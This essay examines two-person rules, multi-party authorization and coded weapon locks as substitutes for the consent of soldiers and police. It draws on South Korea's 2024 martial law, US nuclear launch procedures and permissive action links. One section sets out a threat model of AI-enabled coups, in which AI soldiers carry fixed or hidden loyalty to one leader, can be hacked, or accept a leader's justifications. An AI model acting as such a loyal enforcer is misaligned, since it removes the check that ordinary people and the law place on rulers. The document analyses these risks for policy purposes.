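# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization as substitutes for the consent of soldiers and police

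## What the consent of enforcers did

A two-person rule allows a given act only if a second qualified person is present or also acts. Multi-party authorization extends this to larger groups by requiring several people to approve an action before a system carries it out. Nuclear forces have relied on such rules for decades, and some writers on AI policy now propose them for armed drones, robots and policing systems that could do the work of soldiers and police officers. Rulers today need enforcer consent, the willingness of soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and the possibility of refusal is a check on rulers' power. The rules would substitute for that check, because machines cannot refuse orders unless someone builds them to.

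### The dependence of rulers on those who obey them

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. He thought guards were poor protection, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. In his view, a tyranny depends instead on a chain of people who profit from it: five or six who have the ruler's ear, six hundred under them, six thousand under those, and so on down to millions.

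In "Of the First Principles of Government" (*Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, 1742), Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Even an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor who could drive his unarmed subjects like beasts, he wrote, had to lead the soldiers around him by their opinion. On this view, a government is secure if those who hold the force believe that it serves their interest, whatever everyone else believes.

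Gene Sharp, a twentieth-century theorist of nonviolent action, turned this observation into a strategy. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he wrote that rulers have no "self-generating power" and depend on the cooperation of institutions, specialists and the population. He also wrote in *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980) that a ruler's power weakens roughly in proportion to the assistance his paid "helpers" and agents withdraw, provided they can keep refusing under punishment.

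### South Korea, 3 December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, who was in conflict with the opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law on television. The army chief then issued a decree that banned political activity and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, authorized soldiers to arrest lawmakers who tried to enter the Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, but a vote needed 150 members present. Much therefore depended on whether soldiers and police could keep lawmakers out, or remove them, before the vote.

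The Constitutional Court set out the orders in the judgment that removed Yoon from office (unofficial English translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Yoon told his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send troops to the Assembly and to the National Election Commission, where they were to inspect the computer systems. He told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside. He called the national police chief six times, and police sealed the building. The defence minister ordered the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's Speaker and several party leaders. Yoon told the deputy head of the intelligence service to help.

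Many of the people who received these orders refused them, delayed them or carried them out only in part. Most of the cases in the table come from Yoomin Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). The special forces commander's case comes from his own account, which he gave three days later and Bloomberg reported in *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

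| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace | Let the special forces' helicopters through | Refused three times, first at 22:46, because nobody gave a clear purpose for the flight; the helicopters arrived at 23:40, some 40 minutes late |
| Lt. Gen. Kwak Jong-geun, Army Special Warfare Command | Send troops to the Assembly; drag lawmakers out | Sent the troops; says he refused to have lawmakers dragged out, judging it clearly illegal |
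| Col. Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops to wait on the far side of the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands |
| Lt. Col. Kim Hyung-ki | Drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens | Responded passively |
| Col. Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers of the counterintelligence command | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that the seizure would break the constitution and the Martial Law Act |
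| Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the 1st Corps | Set up a joint police and military situation room | Reported that the order was illegal; the corps sent no troops |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Send police to the Assembly; arrest lawmakers; locate people on a list | Sent the police; made no arrests and did not trace the people listed |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help with the arrests | Did not help |

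The Korea Times (2024) reported that lower-ranking soldiers on their way to take the election commission's servers stopped at a convenience store to eat instant noodles. No server left the building. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law. Ju-min Park and Jack Kim reported for Reuters that 190 lawmakers voted. The government lifted martial law about six hours after Yoon declared it.

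Many soldiers and police did obey. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances and more than 200 soldiers entered the grounds, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. The Constitutional Court found that soldiers at the election commission restricted access, took the duty staff's phones and recorded the computer systems. The enforcers were also only one obstacle among several. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to citizens who stood in front of armoured vehicles, while The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) points to orders so vague that field commanders had little more to go on than "occupy the National Assembly". The officers' accounts need some caution, since each had reason to present himself well. Kwak at first attributed the order to drag out lawmakers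 to the defence minister, but by February 2025 he was testifying that Yoon had given it to him directly by telephone, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders, ex-spy agency official testify against president* (2025). Yoon's lawyers deny it. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon gave the order, and it credited the Assembly's quick vote to both public resistance and the passive way in which soldiers and police did their duties.

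That passivity may have mattered as much as the constitutional text. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. A district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection; he maintains that the declaration was only a warning to the opposition, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

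### Five functions

The Korean case suggests that the consent of enforcers has at least five distinct features: many enforcers are needed, they judge separately, they see what is happening on the spot, they can stop at any moment, and they hold the physical force themselves. A substitute might preserve only some of these.

A ruler who needed the consent of enforcers needed it from many people, and the other effects of consent depended on this. Closing a parliament takes drivers, pilots, guards, lawyers and switchboard operators, and a ruler has to secure the cooperation of everyone whose work the plan requires. He may not even know who they are. Colonel Kim was not part of the assault force, and no one had designed his post as a check on the president, but he controlled airspace that the helicopters had to cross. Sharp's rule of proportion fits this case badly if one counts people (one colonel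 against some two thousand police and soldiers) and rather better if one considers what each person controlled.

These people also judged separately and on different grounds. Colonel Kim wanted to know the purpose of the flight, Colonel Yoon Bi-na worried that investigators would obtain evidence unlawfully, and Ryu thought the declaration unconstitutional. An argument that satisfied one of them might not have satisfied another. Separate judgement gives uneven results. The 1st Corps stayed in barracks on its legal director's advice, while other corps sent troops. Soldiers' judgements are also never wholly separate, because a soldier deciding whether to obey will consider what the others are going to do.

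Because they were on the spot, some of them knew things that their superiors did not know or had kept from them. According to The Diplomat, the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade looked at the scene, kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. But being there did not guarantee that they understood what was happening. In the hearing that Park and Kim covered, one officer at the Assembly testified that his commander had said there should not be more than 150 people inside, and that he did not know at the time what the number meant.

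Enforcers also have to keep consenting as an operation proceeds. They can go along with the first stage and stop at the second, once they have seen where it leads. Kwak sent his troops but, by his account, balked at the next step, and the police chief closed the Assembly but arrested nobody. A person who signs an order, by contrast, authorizes everything that follows from it, including what they did not foresee.

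Finally, enforcers hold the weapons. If a minister objects, he can resign and the operation goes ahead without him, but if a brigade commander objects, the ruler loses the use of the brigade's rifles and ammunition and needs other armed people to act against the brigade to get them back. In the extreme case, enforcers kill the ruler, as happened to the emperors La Boétie describes, who were killed by their own archers. Soldiers can also use their weapons to seize power for themselves, so their control of those weapons was never purely a safeguard.

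This check has often failed. Won concedes that subordinate officials have carried out many of the worst atrocities on orders from the top. One reason, which La Boétie had already identified, is that a ruler can share the plunder with his guards, giving them a stake in the tyranny.

### Forces that need no persuading

Soldiers and police who refuse orders only some of the time can still deter a coup, because a ruler planning one cannot be sure who will refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove that uncertainty. They observe that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through society. If AI systems surpassed the best human experts at planning, administration and cyber attack, and could control robots able to do a soldier's physical work,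 leaders could replace people with them. A leader must earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, but the AI systems could have a fixed loyalty to one person, who could then order a coup without persuading anybody.

This could work even if machines made up only part of the army. The three authors note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The disloyal command structure could also arise without a plot. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have their obedience, and the developers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which prevails when the two conflict. Other routes include loyalties hidden in the systems by a developer, hacking, and the rapid construction of a new robot force.

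All of this is a forecast about AI "far beyond" what existed when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025. It also assumes that machines replace everyone the operation needs. Robot infantry in Seoul would still have had to get past Colonel Kim, unless a machine also controlled the airspace. Davidson and colleagues grant that armed forces will be cautious, and that public pressure will favour systems that obey the law over systems that obey a leader. An AI soldier that refused illegal orders would restore part of the check that human enforcers provide. But they doubt that armed forces will readily build one, because present military systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators, and commanders may not trust a machine to decide that an order is unlawful. A leader with capable AI advisers might also write a justification that the machines accept.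 If every robot ran the same model, an argument that convinced one would presumably convince them all, so even a large army would no longer provide many separate judgements.

Engineers could therefore build the need for people's consent back into the system. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which cites the Korean commanders, lists multi-party authorization among possible rules for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how much autonomous force any one person may command. In the simplest version, the weapon or robot stays inactive until enough people approve.

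Suppose police drones will act against a crowd only if five of nine named people agree. Each of the nine is an approver, someone whose approval counts towards the required number. The threshold is 5-of-9 (in general k-of-n, meaning any k of the n approvers are enough), so the drones can act even if four approvers refuse. Capture means gaining control of enough approvers, or of the keys the system uses to recognize them, to obtain approval at will. A president who fills five of the seats with loyal friends has captured the panel, even though all nine members still vote. He has had to win over five people, whereas Yoon's plan at the Assembly called on about two thousand.

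Bypass means getting the action done without the approvals the rule requires, as happened in South Korea. South Korean law already contained something close to a panel of approvers, since the cabinet has to deliberate on martial law and the prime minister and the ministers concerned have to countersign the proclamation. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast and, several of them testified, told them of a decision he had already made, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He failed to call nine others, or told them too late. He declared martial law without the countersignatures, and the troops moved anyway. Afterwards he falsified the official proclamation to cover up the lapse, and later destroyed it. His seven-year sentence for this, which also covers his use of the presidential guard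 to resist arrest, became final in July 2026, nineteen months after he declared martial law.

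## The two-person rule in nuclear forces

Yoon could act without his ministers' countersignatures because the troops could move without them. In nuclear forces, military planners have tried to make the second person unavoidable through regulations and equipment design. The US Air Force publishes much of its rulebook, so its land-based missiles are a fairly clear example of what a second person can prevent.

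### The Air Force's two-person concept

The U.S. Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. According to its instruction on nuclear surety (the military term for safety, security and control together), the concept is meant to give people working alone as little chance as possible to make a mistake with a nuclear weapon, its wider system or a critical part, or to do something unauthorized to it (U.S. Air Force, 2020). If anyone does get such a chance, others should find out. A team consists of at least two people whose commander has authorized them for the work. Each must hold a certificate of personal reliability, complete the safety training, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Someone who is merely present does not count, and two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team.

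The rule applies in areas called no-lone zones. Staff must report any case in which one person alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nobody suspects that he did. But a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if it gives him no access to the weapon. During some maintenance work, the Air Force also splits the combinations of two locks between people so that nobody knows both.

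The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply the same idea to the Minuteman III, the country's land-based long-range missile. The rules cover both war and peace. In an emergency, people may depart from most of them, but never from the one that forbids using a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### A launch order, step by step

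*All the King's Weapons* (2025), Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an order from the president to the missile. Planners prepare a set of strike options in peacetime, and lawyers review them against the law of armed conflict. A president who wants something else can ask for a new plan, which gets a quicker legal review.

The order begins with the president. If satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon bring him into a conference with his military and civilian advisers. He might have less than ten minutes to decide. Advisers can argue with him at this point on any grounds, but he does not have to consult them, and none of them has a veto. If he wants to strike when nobody has attacked, he contacts the same command center and has no deadline.

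He then has to prove his identity by reading out a code from a plastic card known as the biscuit. The code has no other function. A military aide who follows him everywhere carries the strike options and communications equipment in a briefcase known as the football. The command center turns the president's order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. It could send this message within a minute.

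The senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, have the best chance of stopping an order. They can see the warning data, ask the president why he wants a strike, and have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. General C. Robert Kehler, who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must also be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and cause harm proportionate to the objective. If a president called without warning, Kehler said, the officer should say they needed more information rather than simply say no.

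The message reaches the missile crews within seconds. In each underground launch control center, a crew of two officers opens a locked safe, takes out sealed authenticators and compares the codes with those in the message. The Air Force's safety rules require both officers to authenticate the order before they start a launch. One may sleep during quiet parts of a shift, but both must stay awake while the container holding the authenticators is unlocked. A mismatch in the codes gives them grounds to stop. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their launch keys together. Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule* that American designers placed the key switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Either officer can therefore prevent the crew from launching by refusing to turn a key.

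But a single crew can neither launch the missiles nor prevent their launch. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers each. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, that counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles (a 2-of-5 threshold). Four officers are therefore enough, and Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if the other six refused. Preventing it would take at least one refusal in each of four crews.

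The other crews also guard against a launch that nobody ordered. A single vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other centers time to notice the command and inhibit it. A crew that sees an unauthorized launch command must begin inhibiting it immediately. At least two centers must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one can, the crews must lock the missile in a safe position or follow special procedures, which normally include removing the launch codes from the equipment.

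Missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them. If an attack knocks out the launch control centers, an aircraft can launch the missiles instead. This redundancy ensures that a proper order gets through even if some crews have died, and presumably also if some refuse.

### What the second officer can judge

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish between the legal and political authority to use nuclear weapons and the physical ability to use them. A two-person rule divides that ability among several people to make it more likely that the weapons will be used only if the person with the authority says so. Lewis and Tertrais present the rule as a common way of managing what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma, which is that the weapons should always launch on a legitimate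 order and never without one.

The two-person rule protects the president's control over nuclear weapons from everyone below him, but it does little to prevent the president from misusing them. The second officer in a launch center checks that the order is authentic and that his colleague is not acting alone. The authenticators do not show whether the order is lawful or whether the person who gave it is sane.

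In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. He had served in the Air Force for more than twenty years and had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering said he would carry out a lawful order and only wanted to know what safeguards existed at the top. The Air Force replied that a launch officer had no need to know this, and it discharged him in 1975.

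The Air Force had an understandable reason to want officers who did not question launch orders. If every crew made its own inquiry into the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever fly. But ruling out such questions also took away most of what makes an enforcer's consent useful. Colonel Kim in Seoul could hold up the helicopters when nobody gave him a clear purpose for the flight. Missile officers can also refuse an order, but they have very little basis for doing so, because they sit underground with almost no information about why it was given, or even whether an attack is under way. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that they presume orders from the chain of command to be legal.

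Crews would also take a large personal risk in deciding whether to obey. Disobeying a lawful order can bring five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Obeying an unlawful order is also an offence, and crews are badly placed to judge whether an order is lawful. Lewis and Tertrais mention at least one American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. They still expect military discipline to prevail in the vast majority of cases, and think that crews might follow even an irrational order during a crisis.

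Officers higher up know more, but the law may help them less than it seems to. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a president could go "pretty far" and stay within the law if he was trying to prevent enormous harm to the United States. In Weaver's example, killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it really would save 170 million Americans. He was not very worried about a president who went mad when there was no crisis, but he thought there was much less protection against one who behaved erratically in a war.

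Official descriptions leave some doubt about how far the officers may go in opposing an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of Congress, states that military advisers may counsel the president and "are then required to transmit and implement the orders". Kehler's account includes a duty to refuse illegal orders. The two accounts are consistent if the primer means lawful orders, but an officer with a few minutes to decide would have little time to resolve the ambiguity.

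Senior officials have twice tried to add a check on the president. In 1974, while President Nixon was drinking heavily and facing removal from office, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military to bring any emergency order from Nixon to him or the secretary of state first. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* notes that nobody knows what would have happened if Nixon had ordered one.

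### How one person came to decide

American presidents first took control of nuclear weapons to restrain their use. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the detailed orders for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Harry Truman had little part in them. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

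Three years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. The weapons had no locks then, so whoever had one could set it off. In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which reserved the decision for the president. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in under half an hour, the reason for sole authority became the need for a quick response. For some years presidents also gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

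In 1962 President John F. Kennedy, unsure how far his authority went, asked his military advisers in writing whether he could order an immediate nuclear attack on the communist bloc without consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs. They told him that he could. Later reforms have mostly concerned people other than the president. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that these reforms guarded against rogue commanders and against mistakes in silos and on submarines, but left the decision to launch with the president.

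### Launch authority in other countries

Every nuclear state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people at some point in the process. Lewis and Tertrais find more variety in who decides to use the weapons. Parliamentary governments tend to expect a collective decision even if the prime minister has the formal power, while presidential systems tend to leave the decision to one person. Most of the details in the table come from the Union of Concerned Scientists and describe the position in about 2017. The entries for Russia and the contrast with the United States also draw on Lewis and Tertrais. Governments keep most of this secret, and some of the evidence was already old in 2017.

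| State | Who can order a launch | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Advise; officers may refuse an unlawful order |
| Russia | The president, in a system close to the American one | Unclear |
| France | The president | Two senior officers advise and validate the order, but do not share the decision |
| Britain | The prime minister | A former defence chief said that the chief could appeal to the monarch; another expert thought the order would not pass through him |
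| China | Unclear: a party committee, the Central Military Commission or its chairman | Launch units reportedly need two separate orders; different commands hold missiles and warheads |
| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs | The national security adviser may be able to block an order in practice |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority | The armed forces would probably decide, despite nominal civilian control |
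| Israel | The prime minister together with other senior figures, reportedly | The defence minister and military chiefs reportedly have a say |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, apparently alone | Nothing known |

Of the arrangements listed here, China's two orders would come closest to a two-person rule above the launch crew, because a unit that received only one would not have permission to launch. But the evidence for the two orders dates from 2003, and Xi Jinping has since reorganized the armed forces. The second order also adds no independent judgment if the same leader controls both chains of command. The members of India's council, by contrast, might well disagree with one another, but outsiders don't know whether the prime minister needs their votes.

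### Adding a second official at the top

Several American proposals would put another person or institution between the president and the command center. They differ in what that person or institution would check.

- In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike, which they regard as an obvious act of war.
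- Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 under which the secretary of defense would have to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal.
- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed in 2017 that the secretary of defense certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could name a designee, and the requirement would lapse under enemy attack.
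- Lewis and Tertrais would have Congress oblige the president, if time allowed, to confer with the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None of them would have a veto.

The usual objection to requiring a second signature is that, if Russian missiles were on their way to the American silos, a president who waited for it might lose the land-based missiles before he could use them. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that this is one scenario among several. A first strike by the United States would not face this time limit, and a small attack by another country could not destroy the means of retaliation. Even after a large Russian attack, the submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. This answers the objection fairly well for rules confined to first strikes, as most of the proposals are. The hard part of such a rule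 is deciding what counts as an enemy attack. Congress or the Pentagon would have to define this, and Knight-Boyle worries that people in the chain of command would end up arguing about it during a crisis.

William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would reduce the time pressure by taking the land-based missiles off alert and giving up the option of launching them on warning. Weaver objects that the Minuteman's guidance system was designed to run continuously and often fails to restart properly after maintenance. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

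A related worry is that an enemy might doubt an American nuclear threat if two people had to agree to carry it out. Lewis and Tertrais looked for evidence that adversaries find collective decision-making less credible and found none. They add that NATO's collective use of nuclear weapons requires the consensus of all its members, although the United States, Britain and France can each still act alone. The lack of evidence is not very strong support for collective control, since no one has tested the threats of a state that uses it in a nuclear war. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who claim that the delay would be dangerous.

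The constitutional objection may be harder to overcome. The Congressional Research Service's primer treats the president's authority as inherent in his role as commander-in-chief, so a law that gave somebody else a veto might be invalid. Knight-Boyle adds that letting an unelected official overrule an elected president would be undemocratic. Markey and Lieu can answer that the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Knight-Boyle replies that this helps less if the country is already at war, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress. Whether Congress can limit the launch power was unresolved in 2017, according to a summary of the research service's work in the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. A duty to consult would be legally safer than a veto, but a president could consult and still launch.

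Most people suggest the secretary of defense as the second person. Knight-Boyle doubts that someone whom the president chose, and can dismiss, would restrain him. Nixon had appointed Schlesinger, and Schlesinger still tried to get in his way, but one such case is little evidence that appointees usually resist. The ministers whom Yoon summoned to hear his decision did not stop him. Another option is the vice president, whom voters elect and the president cannot dismiss, though presidential candidates pick their running mates with loyalty in mind. Knight-Boyle also asks what would happen if the second official died in an attack or simply disagreed. Designees would help if the official died. But a second approver is meant to be able to block a launch by disagreeing, at least when the United States has not been attacked.

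Knight-Boyle doubts that anyone has found an alternative to sole authority with acceptable drawbacks, and concludes that the only full solution may be to eliminate the weapons. Requiring a second certificate for first strikes would fall short of that standard because it would leave most nuclear dangers unchanged, but it would still cover the case that worried Hering.

None of the proposals has changed the American system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated January 2026) describes a large programme to replace parts of the command network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems. The network is still meant to support the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. In April 2026 an unverified claim about Trump and the nuclear codes prompted another public argument about who could stop him. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reported that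 launch authority still rested with the president.

### Three officers on B-59

The best-known case in which an additional officer's consent may have prevented nuclear use happened on the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers hunting the submarine in the western Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were low, the heat on board was severe, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

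In the usual account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo. On the other submarines in the group, a captain needed only the political officer's agreement. B-59 was also carrying Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, so three officers had to agree. The political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, supported the captain, but Arkhipov refused.

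If this is right, the three men had a quite different job from a Minuteman crew's. They had to decide whether a war had started, with no message from Moscow to authenticate, and Arkhipov could argue with the captain about what the explosions meant.

The testimony is weaker than the story suggests. The main witness is Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, whose account appeared in 2002, forty years after the event. He recalled that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to make the torpedo ready, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a vote. Arkhipov gave his own account in 1997, a year before he died. He placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and shining searchlights, and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

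Some veterans of the group have doubted that a launch was ever close, and the captains later disagreed about what instructions they had received for using the torpedoes. The rule that three officers had to consent seems to rest on recollections and retellings rather than on a published order. The more modest claim that Arkhipov was present and that Savitsky consulted him before surfacing is better supported. Arkhipov happened to be travelling with that submarine, and by the usual account the captains of the other three needed one fewer person's consent.

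## Coded locks inside the weapon

The rule on B-59 that three officers had to agree before firing, if it existed, worked only as long as the officers chose to follow it. In June 1962, four months before that incident, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, and nobody can arm the weapon without the right code. It can stop a crew without the code even if all of them have agreed to fire.

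### American bombs on allied runways

In the early 1960s about 7,000 American nuclear weapons were with NATO commands in Europe, many of them meant for allied forces. American law required the United States to keep possession of them. Late in 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of what they found in Germany and Turkey. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons stood on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

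The story has probably been embellished, but the chairman, Chet Holifield, described the same weakness at a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He called American custody of some weapons a token. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about officers seizing the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". During the tour, Agnew had suggested an electronic device whose master control Americans would hold, and the weapons laboratories began work on it soon afterwards. Its developers first called it a prescribed action link, then chose a name that sounded less restrictive, hoping to placate the military.

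Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Kennedy ordered the locks in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962. The Cuban missile crisis did not begin until that October, although Anderson presents the order as a response to it.

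Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had given him five programmes to choose from. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on the highest alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered weapons held by American forces, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, and Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project the highest national priority.

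The Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have locks during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy thought the Soviet Union might attack them in reprisal for an American attack on Cuba, and he had to rely on orders to stop their crews from firing without his knowledge. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, assured him that such orders had already been issued, but Kennedy wanted new ones. Nitze told him that the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected because a new order would compromise their standing instructions, according to History News Network's account of the recorded conversation.

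### What the locks were for

Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy listed four possible purposes for a lock:

- to stop one psychotic individual from using a weapon;
- to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

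Wiesner ordered his list by technical difficulty, so although the fear of a mad officer comes first, as Anderson writes, its position doesn't show that it worried Wiesner most. He thought existing precautions already dealt with the lone psychotic at least in part. He considered seizure the hardest case, because a complete solution would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

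Preventing unauthorized use by American forces in combat meant restraining people who might be sane and loyal. Anderson imagines a local commander under pressure who thinks Washington would let him use the bomb if it knew how bad things were. In Seoul, local commanders used their knowledge of the situation to hold back. An officer whose unit is about to be overrun also knows something his superiors do not, but that knowledge might lead him to start a nuclear war. A lock stops him from using the weapon on his own judgement, but he can still refuse to use it.

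### Military objections

The armed forces were more concerned with the "always" side of the always/never problem. A lock that made unauthorized use less likely would also make the weapon less likely to work when a proper order came. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness more important.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the chiefs' objection to the locks to Holifield's committee in September 1962. He accepted locks where foreigners might get hold of the weapons, but was much more doubtful about locking weapons that only Americans handled. He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they could not use, and the United States would in effect have disarmed itself.

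Holifield was glad to hear it. His committee had pressed for the locks as protection against allies, spies and saboteurs, but thought them an unnecessary obstruction on American ships. The committee had also seen how poor the communications were. One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

Wiesner had tried to answer this objection in advance. He told Kennedy that the code could be kept at any level of command, and that in an emergency a headquarters could release it to the American officer looking after the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock, but its use would also depend just as much on that officer's judgement. This arrangement suited a force that wanted flexibility, but it meant that installing the locks did very little to determine who controlled the weapon.

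The locks spread slowly. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller American weapons in Europe still had no PALs. The military eventually accepted the locks, partly because it could scatter locked weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack without losing control of them.

### How the locks developed

The simplest locks were mechanical. In one that Wiesner described, a combination lock covered a socket, and nobody could arm the weapon without putting a plug into that socket. Later combination locks had four digits and could enforce the two-person rule through split knowledge, in which two people each know half of the number and neither can open the lock alone.

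Permissive action links (PALs) are coded switches inside nuclear weapons. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists the published categories of PAL and says that arming a weapon takes two different codes, which the operators must enter at or nearly at the same time, so that nobody can do it alone.

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Before PALs | Combination | Mechanical lock |
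| A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch; mostly gone by 1987 |
| B | 4 digits | Works from the ground or from the aircraft; later versions lock up after a limited number of wrong tries, until someone resets them |
| C | 6 digits, one code | Limited tries, then lockout |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |

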